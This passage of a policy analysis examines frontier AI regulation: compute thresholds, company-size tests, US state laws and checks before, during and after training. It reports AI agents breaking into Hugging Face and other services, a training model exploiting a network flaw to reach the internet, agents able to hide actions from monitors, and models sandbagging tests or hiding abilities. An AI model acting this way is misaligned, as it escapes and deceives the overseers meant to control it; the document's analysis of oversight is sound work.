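Counting only pretraining compute misses improvements made after pretraining, which take little compute but can make a model much more capable. In 2024, Heim and Koessler cited estimates that such improvements can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They still had good reasons for leaving later training out of the count. Fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the compute of pretraining, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Companies also fine-tune the same model many times, and recounting each version would be tedious.

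Reinforcement learning has since become harder to ignore. Soon after OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* suggested adding reinforcement learning to the count. Officials would then have to decide what reinforcement learning includes. Much of the computation goes into the model's attempts at tasks, and a developer could argue that these attempts are use of the model and that training is only the later adjustment of its parameters. The FRONTIER Act's wording probably covers both, but a drafter could remove the doubt with one more sentence.

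A company that fine-tunes another company's published model might count as the developer of a frontier model if the original was already above 10^26 FLOP, even if fine-tuning added only a tiny fraction to the total. Under California's SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model only if it used more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Otherwise, the result would have been a "derivative" of the original.

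### How the threshold loses its meaning

A fixed amount of compute corresponds to a fixed level of capability only while training methods stand still. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds* found that better algorithms do the work of a doubled compute budget every nine months, which is a gain in algorithmic efficiency of about 2.5 times a year. If a capability costs *C* today and efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it costs

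*C* / *r*^*t*

The table applies this to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. Its first row uses the nine-month estimate, and the faster rates are illustrative. The last column uses Heim and Koessler's 2024 price for computing.

| Gain per year | Compute needed in two years | Time until it falls to 10^25 | Computing bill in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.6 × 10^25 | 30 months | $11 million |
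| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months | $8 million |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months | $2 million |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months | $20,000 |

If the computation needed to match a given model falls by a factor of 3 each year, a developer could match today's 10^26 model in about two years with a run close to the European threshold. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, that run would be well below both thresholds, and at a factor of 60, a graduate student could afford it. The amount of computation a dollar buys also doubles about every two years, which would roughly halve the costs in the last column.

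Lowering the threshold as efficiency improves would keep it tied to the same level of capability, but would also extend the rule to universities and startups. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it. Heim and Koessler argue that the threshold need not fall as fast as efficiency rises, because a given capability may become less dangerous as society adapts. Their argument is more plausible for hacking, where defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, than for engineered diseases, where defences take much longer to build.

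Developers can also make a model more capable after training by using more computation when someone runs it. A model that reasons for longer, or makes several attempts and keeps the best one, often does better than the same model answering immediately. This computation doesn't count towards training compute, so the number of agents that broke into Hugging Face in July and the length of their runs would not have affected whether their models crossed a training threshold.

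Copying capability through distillation costs less than creating it. A developer trains a smaller "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", and the student can acquire a good part of the teacher's ability from a run far below the threshold. The EU count would include the computation that produced the answers, but the recital does not mention the much larger amount used to train the teacher. A company can also distil a rival's model by buying access and collecting its answers. Anthropic wants governments to set up channels for reporting such "distillation attacks". LawAI warned California's advisers that models below a threshold might come to deserve coverage, citing distillation, efficiency and computation at the time of use.

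US export controls once relied on a computing threshold that became obsolete. In 1991, officials restricted exports of "supercomputers", defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations a second, to keep them from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so the Clinton administration raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994 and 7,000 million in 1996. Four more increases brought it to 85,000 million by the end of 2000. By then, anyone could link many unrestricted computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. The government kept this type of limit until 2006, although by Winter and Bullock's account it had shown no significant relation to its purpose for nearly seven years.

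A training threshold avoids one of these weaknesses because it counts the total compute across all machines, so spreading a run over several data centres does not reduce the figure. The export rule measured the speed of a single machine, so a buyer could get around it by using many. Distributed training does make a run harder to detect, because no single cloud company sees all of it. Transformer considers secret training very unlikely, since a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That argument is fair for the largest American companies today, but it becomes weaker as efficiency brings the cost of the same capability down to a few million dollars.

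Staying just under a threshold is legal and much easier than hiding a training run that exceeds it. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified two of its chips to comply and sold them there. The Commerce Department banned those exports a year later. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, an AI developer could similarly plan a pretraining run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP and make up the difference with better data and longer reasoning.

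### How many models will cross it

A fixed threshold will miss some models it should cover as algorithms become more efficient, and cover some it shouldn't as computing grows. To estimate the effect of growth in computing, Kumar and Manning projected the world's total AI computation, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 30 to 40 percent of it would go to training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their 90 percent ranges for the cumulative number of released models, with the median in brackets.

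| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 32–64 (45) | 3–11 (7) |
| 2026 | 51–119 (77) | 12–38 (24) |
| 2027 | 76–201 (117) | 27–81 (47) |
| 2028 | 103–306 (165) | 45–148 (81) |

Early counts are consistent with the forecast. The forecast method gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and the research group Epoch AI had counted 24. By mid-April 2025 Epoch's count was 30, after six new models in two months. At that pace the total would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, which is above the forecast's median but within its range. A count for the end of 2026 would be a stronger test, but any such count depends largely on outsiders' estimates. In July 2024, only one of the models above 10^25 FLOP available in Europe had an official figure for its training compute.

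The forecast covers a different set of models from those a regulator would have to supervise. It includes, for example, models released only in China, and image and video generators that the EU Act may not cover. It leaves out modified versions of existing models, which could add many more. It also relies on proportions from before the spread of reasoning models. If developers now put a larger share of their computing into running models rather than training them, fewer models will cross the threshold than Kumar and Manning expect, even as capability keeps rising.

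How much the growth matters depends on what the rule requires. An agency could easily process 165 notices, but it would struggle to test 165 models for their ability to help with weapons. Most of those models would by then be well behind the frontier, and a new model trained on 9 × 10^24 FLOP with the methods of 2028 could outperform some of them without being covered by the law.

### Other ways to pick out the dangerous runs

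Drafters could use a different measure. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists benchmark scores, the number of users, the number of parameters, how people use the model, and the company's revenue. The main alternatives based on the model or its training compare as follows.

| Trigger | What it measures | When it is known | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | What the model can do | During or after training | Tests miss abilities, and developers can game them |
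| Relative threshold | How close a run is to the largest so far | Before training, if the largest run is public | Dangerous models drop out as the frontier advances |
| Training cost | Money spent on the run | Roughly, before training | Prices fall and accounting methods differ |
| Effective compute | Compute adjusted for better methods | After training | No agreed yardstick |
| Number of users | How far the model has spread | After release | Too late for a rule on training |

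Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger itself, and *Advanced AI Framework* accepts that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on them, as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. But small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and researchers disagree about which tests are adequate. A company could also choose tests its model does badly on, or train the model to do badly while keeping the underlying ability. The bigger problem for a rule that applies before training is that there is no model to test yet. Researchers have tried to forecast a model's abilities before training it, but Heim and Koessler consider such forecasts highly unreliable.

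A relative threshold covers the models nearest to the frontier, even as the frontier moves. Kumar and Manning studied one that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. An agency could plan its staffing around that forecast, and officials would not have to keep revising a fixed compute figure.

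But a model can leave the scope of such a rule without becoming any safer. Suppose the largest run so far used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a model trained on 10^26 is covered. If a rival then completes a run of 2 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26, and developers can train more models like the first one without supervision. This may be acceptable if lawmakers mainly fear surprises, because nobody has seen what the newest and largest models can do. But a model that could help someone make a pathogen would be just as helpful after a rival has built something bigger. Developers would also need to know the size of their rivals' largest runs, which companies may prefer to keep secret. Fixing the threshold for three months at a time, as Kumar and Manning suggest, would at least let developers know whether a run is covered when they begin it.

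A dollar threshold is convenient because every company keeps accounts, and it directly excludes small firms. But it is a worse guide to capability than compute because the price of the same run falls as chips improve. Companies and officials can also disagree about whether to include salaries, failed experiments or discounts on chips. At the rental price Heim and Koessler used, which they call optimistic, a run of 10^26 operations would have cost $70 million, below SB 1047's $100 million threshold.

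Effective compute is training compute adjusted for algorithmic progress. If a developer's methods are ten times as efficient as those behind a reference model, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 10^26. This would correct for the drift in the efficiency table, but it requires measuring efficiency, which depends on the task. A method might be ten times as efficient for predicting text but only three times as efficient for programming. A company would also have to reveal valuable secrets for an official to check the measurement. Heim and Koessler think the measure is useful inside companies but advise regulators against using it for now.

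Legislators can also combine tests, and the result depends heavily on whether they join them with "and" or "or". Suppose a compute threshold catches 80 percent of dangerous models and 20 percent of harmless ones, a capability test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones, and the two tests make errors independently. A rule that covers only models caught by both tests would then cover 64 percent of dangerous models and 2 percent of harmless ones. A rule that covers models caught by either test would cover 96 percent of dangerous models and 28 percent of harmless ones.

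| Rule | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 80% | 20% |
| Compute and capability | 64% | 2% |
| Compute or capability | 96% | 28% |

A rule that covers only models meeting both tests exempts nearly all the harmless models but misses more than a third of the dangerous ones. A rule that covers models meeting either test misses very few dangerous models, but every developer must then test every model to find out whether the law applies. Some versions of SB 1047 resembled the second rule, because they also covered models with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold. Transformer calls that clause "a bit of a fudge" but defends it as better than nothing in a fast-moving industry.

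### The threshold as a filter

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and computation needed to develop a model or on its actual risks. Defenders of compute thresholds reply that it can depend on both. Regulators can use a threshold only to select models for a closer look, then use tests of those models to decide what their developers must do. Heim and Koessler compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological assessments, in which officials first check whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level and investigate thoroughly only if it does. Without such a filter, Transformer argues, startups would have to pay for thousands of tests on models that almost certainly pose no danger.

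This two-stage approach is a good answer to the charge of over-inclusiveness. The developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold has to submit a notification and have the model tested, but can then drop any precautions that prove unnecessary. The approach does much less about under-inclusiveness. Only models above the threshold are tested, so the tests cannot catch dangerous models that the threshold misses. Efficiency gains, distillation and longer reasoning all increase the number of capable models below the threshold. Transformer replies that new dangers will probably appear first in the largest models, where testers will find them. If so, the threshold can still give governments early warning of a dangerous capability, even if it cannot keep that capability out of smaller models later.

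The filter argument also limits what a compute threshold can justify. Heim and Koessler say that a cruder proxy should trigger less burdensome and more provisional duties, and that stricter duties call for a higher threshold. On that reasoning, 10^25 or 10^26 is a sensible trigger for notifying the government, guarding the weights and testing the model. A ban on starting a run is harder to justify at those levels, because the developer has no finished model to test and so can't show that the filter caught a harmless project. The threshold for a ban could be set far above any existing run, where it would catch fewer harmless projects and where uncertainty about new abilities is greatest. The ban would still miss a dangerous model trained with less compute.

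## Which developers should a rule cover?

A rule based on training compute applies to one model at a time, but the failures behind the July 2026 break-ins included poor monitoring and poor communication between OpenAI's teams, which are not features of any model. Entity-based regulation is meant to address this kind of conduct by regulating the company. A developer is covered once it reaches a certain size, usually measured by revenue or research spending, and the rules can then apply to everything it does.

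### The case for regulating the company

Dean Ball, the critic of early regulation, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment before Ball joined the Trump administration. They argue that some serious risks have little to do with a model's properties. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and trains powerful models of its own. It might hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to stop reckless decisions. A rule about how developers handle models above 10^26 FLOP would not address any of these failures.

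Models can also be more dangerous together than individually. Suppose a company's best model is a skilled autonomous agent that lacks information about making pathogens, while a weaker model on the same servers has it. Each might pass its safety tests, but the two could do serious harm together. Dozens of small models working in parallel create a similar problem, because each may fall below the compute threshold. And if a company uses a misaligned model to train new models or monitor its security, the misalignment can spread to otherwise sound systems.

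Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks and drug makers. US regulators approve drugs one at a time, which works because drug development is slow and a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it is made. Banks and insurers offer services continuously, and a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. US law therefore regulates many financial firms as whole companies instead of approving each product, with duties that vary by the firm's size. A widely used AI system is more like a bank's service, since attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it and the developer has to keep responding.

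The comparison fits models that a company runs on its own servers, but it fits published weights less well because the developer cannot monitor or repair the copies. A published model is closer to a drug that nobody can recall, which is a reason to examine the model itself before release, even if the company is well run.

Regulating the company also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and change the software around them. If the law requires a report for each new model, officials must decide which of these changes produce one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a company report at regular intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency it has found in anything it is training, storing or running. The company would also report major decisions between those reports. They concede that someone still has to detect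 and measure those abilities.

### Where to draw the line

The sample statute applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The $1 billion figure is illustrative. Lawmakers could choose another amount, count only spending on computing, or combine a spending test with a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten US companies are at the frontier, and expect that list to change more slowly than the technology.

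A company might try to escape the rule by dividing its research among subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, using methods such as the common-control tests in banking law, and with so few companies to watch, they would easily notice evasion on this scale. California's SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer and its affiliates together. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it or share its owner, so a subsidiary of Google could not count as small. But researchers who leave Google to found an independent company start with no revenue, and an investor's minority stake makes the start-up an affiliate only if it gives the investor control.

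Most recent texts use company size together with a compute threshold:

| Text | Training compute | Company size |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | None | More than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year, for the heavier duties |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research |

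The three state laws use almost the same words. The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A California State Assembly committee analysis says the sponsors of SB 53 raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to answer opponents' concerns. New York's original test, described in Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, covered developers who had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. The legislature later replaced it with California's revenue test, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

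Revenue is easier to establish than research spending, since companies can argue about which salaries and experiments count as AI research. But revenue usually comes later than the spending. A laboratory that trains its first frontier model in 2027, begins selling it in 2028 and earns $700 million that year would become a large developer under these laws only in January 2029. A spending test would probably cover the laboratory while it was still training the model, especially if the test counted planned spending.

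Total revenue is also a poor measure of a company's involvement in AI. *More on SB 53*, a critical post written before the bill passed, cites a count of about 9,100 US companies with sales above $500 million, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. The compute threshold excludes nearly all of them, because they don't train frontier models. But a retailer that did train one would face the full set of duties from its first run, while a specialist laboratory with a more capable model and no sales would not. The post objects that a model trained on 10^26 FLOP is no safer because "a lean startup trained it". It also points out that a large company could pay a small, exempt one to do the training.

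Anthropic's framework partly corrects this by counting only revenue from AI and adding research spending as an alternative. A company can still meet either test without doing anything very dangerous, for example by spending $1 billion on many modest models. The compute test therefore remains useful.

### What smaller frontier developers must do

The state laws place some duties on any company that trains a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, however small the company is. They call such a company a "frontier developer", and it has further duties if its revenue is above a set level. The table is based on the text of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

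| Subject | Smaller frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Report when releasing a model | Basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses | The same, with summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | The same |
| False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Prohibited | Prohibited |
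| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one |
| Catastrophic risk from internal use | No duty to send assessments | Send the state summaries of any assessments, normally every three months |
| Independent audit | No duty | Every year in Illinois, from 2028 |

The duties on smaller developers are light and may also be hard to enforce. New York's civil penalties for failing to report an incident or publish a required document apply to large frontier developers. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 says that law's penalty, up to $1 million per violation, also applies to large frontier developers. A small developer that conceals an incident would be breaking the law but would not face these penalties.

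### Would a compute line catch start-ups?

In October 2026 the investor David Sacks, whom President Trump had picked as his AI adviser after the 2024 election, attacked Anthropic's draft federal bill. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 FLOP still marks the frontier and predicted that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable, though, if they applied only to true frontier companies.

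Sacks is right about a fixed compute threshold alone. Dozens of models have already passed 10^25 FLOP, and a well-funded start-up could afford such a run even at 2024 prices. But the framework behind the bill adds a size test. As Baker Botts describes it, the rules would apply only to developers that train very large models and also exceed a dollar threshold for either revenue or research spending. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and $100 million in research spending would be exempt, however cheap training became. The rules would cover most of Silicon Valley, as Sacks predicts, only if most companies there grew to a size that few people would call a start-up. His objection is strong if the bill keeps the compute threshold but drops the size tests.

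### Four hard cases

Four hypothetical developers show how these tests apply in borderline cases. Three of them, a laboratory, a foreign company and a government agency, have each trained a general-purpose model using 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The fourth, a company with 40 employees, has used 10^23 FLOP to fine-tune a published model that was trained with the same amount of compute as the other three.

| Developer | State laws | Anthropic's June framework |
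|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no revenue that spends $1.2 billion a year on research | Lighter duties only | Covered |
| Small company that fine-tunes a published model | Disputed; lighter duties at most | Not covered |
| Foreign company with $10 billion in revenue | Covered as a large developer, if the state's law reaches it | Covered if its AI revenue or research spending is high enough |
| Federal agency | Not covered | Unclear whether an agency counts as a developer |

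If the laboratory with no revenue never releases its model, it doesn't have to publish the basic report, because release triggers that duty. It can use the model to write its own software and train the model's successors without sending the state any assessment of the risks. New York's original spending test would have covered this laboratory, which spends far more than $100 million on computing. Revenue has some connection with misuse, because a company with no customers gives few people access to its model, but none with the danger that a model will misbehave inside the laboratory. Research spending is a better guide to that danger, because a laboratory that spends more usually trains and runs more models.

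The state laws can be read either to cover or to exclude a company that fine-tunes someone else's model. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold. The post *More on SB 53* concludes that a fine-tuner is not covered, because another company did the original training. A reader replied that the law counts the original run together with any later fine-tuning. JD Supra's *California SB 53 — Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers* likewise advises companies to count the cumulative compute of models they have fine-tuned. The post has the better reading of California's text, because the fine-tuner has not used the original developer's computing power. Illinois's definition is shorter and less clear. An earlier Illinois General Assembly amendment dealt expressly with modified and derivative versions,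 but the final definition omits that clause.

Whether the rules apply to companies that fine-tune another developer's frontier model matters most for large companies outside the AI industry. If they do, a bank with billions in revenue would have to publish a full safety framework after lightly fine-tuning a published frontier model for customer service. New York's requirements don't apply to companies that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but that doesn't settle whether they apply to companies that fine-tune those models.

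Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider, as a rule of thumb, if it uses more than a third of the compute used for the original model. It then has legal duties for the modification. For the published model here, a third is about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost about $47 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price. If the company cannot find or estimate the original compute and the model is one with systemic risk, the cutoff is a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The invented company used 10^23 FLOP, which is below both cutoffs.

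Thresholds based on compute or company size spare thousands of businesses that make harmless changes to models, but neither measure indicates much about how dangerous a modification is. Someone can remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. A rule aimed at that danger would have to depend on what the modification does, and officials would struggle to enforce it against anonymous people with their own copies of the model. New York's original law took a narrower approach, covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amended definition doesn't include that provision, so a distilled model is now covered only if its own training uses more than 10^26 FLOP.

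The foreign company easily passes the revenue test, which isn't limited to sales in the United States. New York's law applies if the model is developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, and Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* describes a similar rule there. SB 53 has no explicit geographical limit, so Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* suggests that it may reach developers outside California. A foreign company that sells access to Americans could lose business if it refused to pay a penalty, but one that publishes its weights and has no US office can ignore a state attorney general, even though its model is just as dangerous as if the company were based in the US. The compute test may also exempt a foreign model regardless of where its developer is based, as it would have exempted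 DeepSeek's cheaply trained model in early 2025.

The federal agency is outside all three state laws. New York and Illinois limit "person" to individuals, companies and other nongovernmental groups. California's Act does not define the word, but states generally cannot regulate federal operations, and all three laws do not count lawful federal activity as a catastrophic risk. An agency also has no revenue in the ordinary sense. These exclusions do not make its model safer. A secret project may guard its weights better than a company would, but it may also train a model specifically to attack computers, and outsiders would be less likely to hear about an accident. Congress would have to write separate rules for such a project and provide for inspectors with security clearances.

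Universities fall between public and private developers. New York exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state, along with the Empire AI consortium, which was created under state law. California has no such exemption, so a private university with $2 billion in tuition, grants and hospital income would apparently count as a large developer there if it trained a frontier model.

### What the exemption assumes

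Exempting small companies makes it easier for them to enter the market and compete with the handful that lead it. It also lets an agency with few experts concentrate on the developers most likely to produce new dangers. But the exemption assumes that dangerous training will remain too expensive for small companies.

The cost of the final training run doesn't guarantee that. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, a company could have paid for 14 runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year and stayed under a $1 billion research limit. Small companies have mostly stayed behind the frontier because they must also pay for experts, data and failed experiments. Those costs also fall as methods spread and AI systems do more of the research. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that models well behind the frontier might one day help many people make biological weapons. They expect that large developers would still need special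 rules, but they write that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate everyone else. They argue that strict limits on who may possess or use such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation.

Lawmakers can exempt small developers from only the expensive duties, which would reduce the damage if the assumption is wrong. An annual audit might deter a new company from training a frontier model, so there is a reasonable case for limiting audits to large developers. Reporting a dangerous incident costs much less, and small companies' reports would be the best early sign that the danger had spread to them. The California and Illinois laws require these reports from every developer that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. The laws encourage, but do not require, these developers to report incidents involving smaller models, and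 a company that has trained only smaller models has no duty to report anything.

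## Should a rule apply before training, during it or at release?

A law can cover the right developers but apply at the wrong time. Officials can learn more about a model at each stage of its development, but by then it may also have done more harm.

| Stage | What officials can check | What they still don't know | Harm that is already possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned compute, security, test plans, results from smaller models | What the model will be able to do | None from this model |
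| During training | Tests of partly trained versions, records of what agents do | How later training will change the model | Escape, theft of the weights |
| Internal use | Tests of the whole model, records of how staff use it | How outsiders will misuse it | Sabotage of company software, flawed successors |
| Release | Tests of the finished product and its safeguards | New uses and modified copies | Misuse by anyone with access |

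Even a company with full access to its own model can learn about a problem late. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks and given to a limited number of staff, who saw failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. A legal check at release would have come too late to prevent these failures, and the model might have passed a check before internal use because the tests that would have caught the problem did not exist yet.

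The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that testing before release is not enough. Someone may steal or leak a model that its developer never meant to release. A model may also recognise a test and hide its abilities, and some dangers may appear only in real use. The risk of theft is a good reason to act earlier. The other two arguments are weaker reasons to assess a system before training, because officials who have only a plan will miss whatever testers miss in a finished model. They better support the Centre's proposal that governments define some systems as too risky to develop at all.

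### Where current laws draw the line

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. Yet Article 52 gives developers two weeks to notify the European Commission after a model meets the compute condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". Developers plan their compute in advance, so this duty can arise before a training run has finished.

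The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models covers more of the training process than the AI Act does. Signatories agree to test models at "trigger points" during development, which they may define by time or training compute, and to continue only if they judge the risks acceptable. A company that has not signed could still use the Act's exemption to argue that the Act does not apply to a model it uses only for its own research and never offers in Europe.

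California's SB 53 covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. Large developers must address catastrophic risk from internal use in their safety frameworks, and must review their precautions when they decide to release a model or "use it extensively internally". But the law gives the state no power to delay a training run. Loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes "death or bodily injury". Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An escape during training that hurts nobody could fall outside both categories.

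OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company applies the two laws. Its processes for assessing and reducing risk cover models the company has "deployed externally, and in some cases internally", and the internal cases concern models that might circumvent oversight. The vetoed SB 1047 would have imposed duties earlier, by requiring developers to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely before they began training a covered model.

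### Notice and approval before a run

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes introducing approval in steps. At first, a company would only notify the government that it planned a large training run. Later, it would also have to submit a risk assessment covering the model's expected abilities, the company's security and its testing plans. Eventually, the company might need a regulator's approval for the run. The regulator would then make a second decision at release, when it could demand more tests or further fine-tuning.

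Auditors could look for unreported training runs by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in large data centres. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with a secret run. The challenge would not reveal anything about what the chip was computing. Governments could also deny large concentrations of advanced chips to companies that refused to take part.

Belfield expected that five to ten companies would be able to do frontier training runs, and that each would do one or two a year. A small expert agency could handle the resulting 5 to 20 applications a year. His estimate fits pretraining better than reinforcement learning, which companies apply to the same model repeatedly and divide among many jobs. Requiring approval for every round would give the agency far more applications, each for a smaller change. But if one approval covered all later rounds, a company could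 add dangerous abilities without further review.

Supporters of approval often compare it with drug licensing. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can block a drug's first human trials if laboratory and animal results look unsafe, and it must approve the drug before the company can sell it. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell identify several ways the comparison fails. A model, unlike a pill, changes with each round of fine-tuning, so it is hard to say what the regulator has approved. The harms of frontier AI are harder to list than a drug's side effects, and they can spread beyond the user. Several companies may also share the work of building and running one system.

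The comparison fits approval before training even less well, because the regulator would be judging a system that nobody had made yet. Belfield's own comparison, with high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches, works better. Before a laboratory starts work on a dangerous virus, inspectors can check its airlocks without knowing what the experiment will show. An AI regulator could similarly check whether a company had cut its training computers off from the internet, protected the weights and arranged a way to stop the run quickly. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, thinks the odds of an AI catastrophe are fairly low and is cautious about new regulation, but he considers rules on training security the least controversial of the current proposals.

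Such an inspection would show that the precautions were adequate for existing models, but the company would be about to train a more capable one, which might escape in a way those models had not. A well-run company could also get approval and then produce a dangerous model, so approval would cover containment but not release.

### Checks during the run

Regulators could also require tests at set points during training. An early version of OpenAI's safety policy, summarised in the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*, called for tests of dangerous abilities at least every time effective training compute doubled.

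Doubling sounds frequent, but half of a run's compute comes after the last intermediate check. In a 26-day run at constant speed, the company would test the model on day 13 and then not again until day 26. If a dangerous ability appeared on day 14, the model could have it for 12 days before anyone tested for it. Suppose the first test comes when the run has used 1 percent of its compute:

| Compute growth between tests | Further tests in the run | Longest gap in a 26-day run |
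|---|---|---|
| 100 percent (doubling) | About 7 | 13 days |
| 10 percent | About 48 | 2.4 days |

More frequent tests narrow the gap, but they take staff time and computing power, and a rushed test can miss more. Compute is also a poor guide to when to test during reinforcement learning, because a little more training can change what a model does.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on the site ai-today.org, describes OpenAI's November proposal for shared thresholds at which a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The proposal would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Developers can track perplexity throughout pretraining, which makes it a convenient trigger for checks. But reinforcement learning can make a model better at hacking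 without making it better at predicting text, so perplexity would have to be one measure among several. The proposal does not specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it.

Monitoring agents between tests can catch some behaviour that a test would miss. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that examines its models' internal activity and actions during training. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces in the system. In the most serious cases, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In such a case, the models could therefore keep working for about an hour after the activity surfaces. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored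 models.

### What stopping a run involved at OpenAI

OpenAI stopped parts of its training twice in 2026. The first pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also hacked four other services in that incident. The company first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the affected jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

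OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued. According to *Path to Astra*, the largest run went ahead on August 28. OpenAI says the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total.

The second pause began after a model in training exploited a flaw in network settings on September 20 and gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on a Chinese technology site, says that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found unknown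 software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI made repairs, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on October 1.

The public learned of the restart on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses they found during a pilot review earlier that year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

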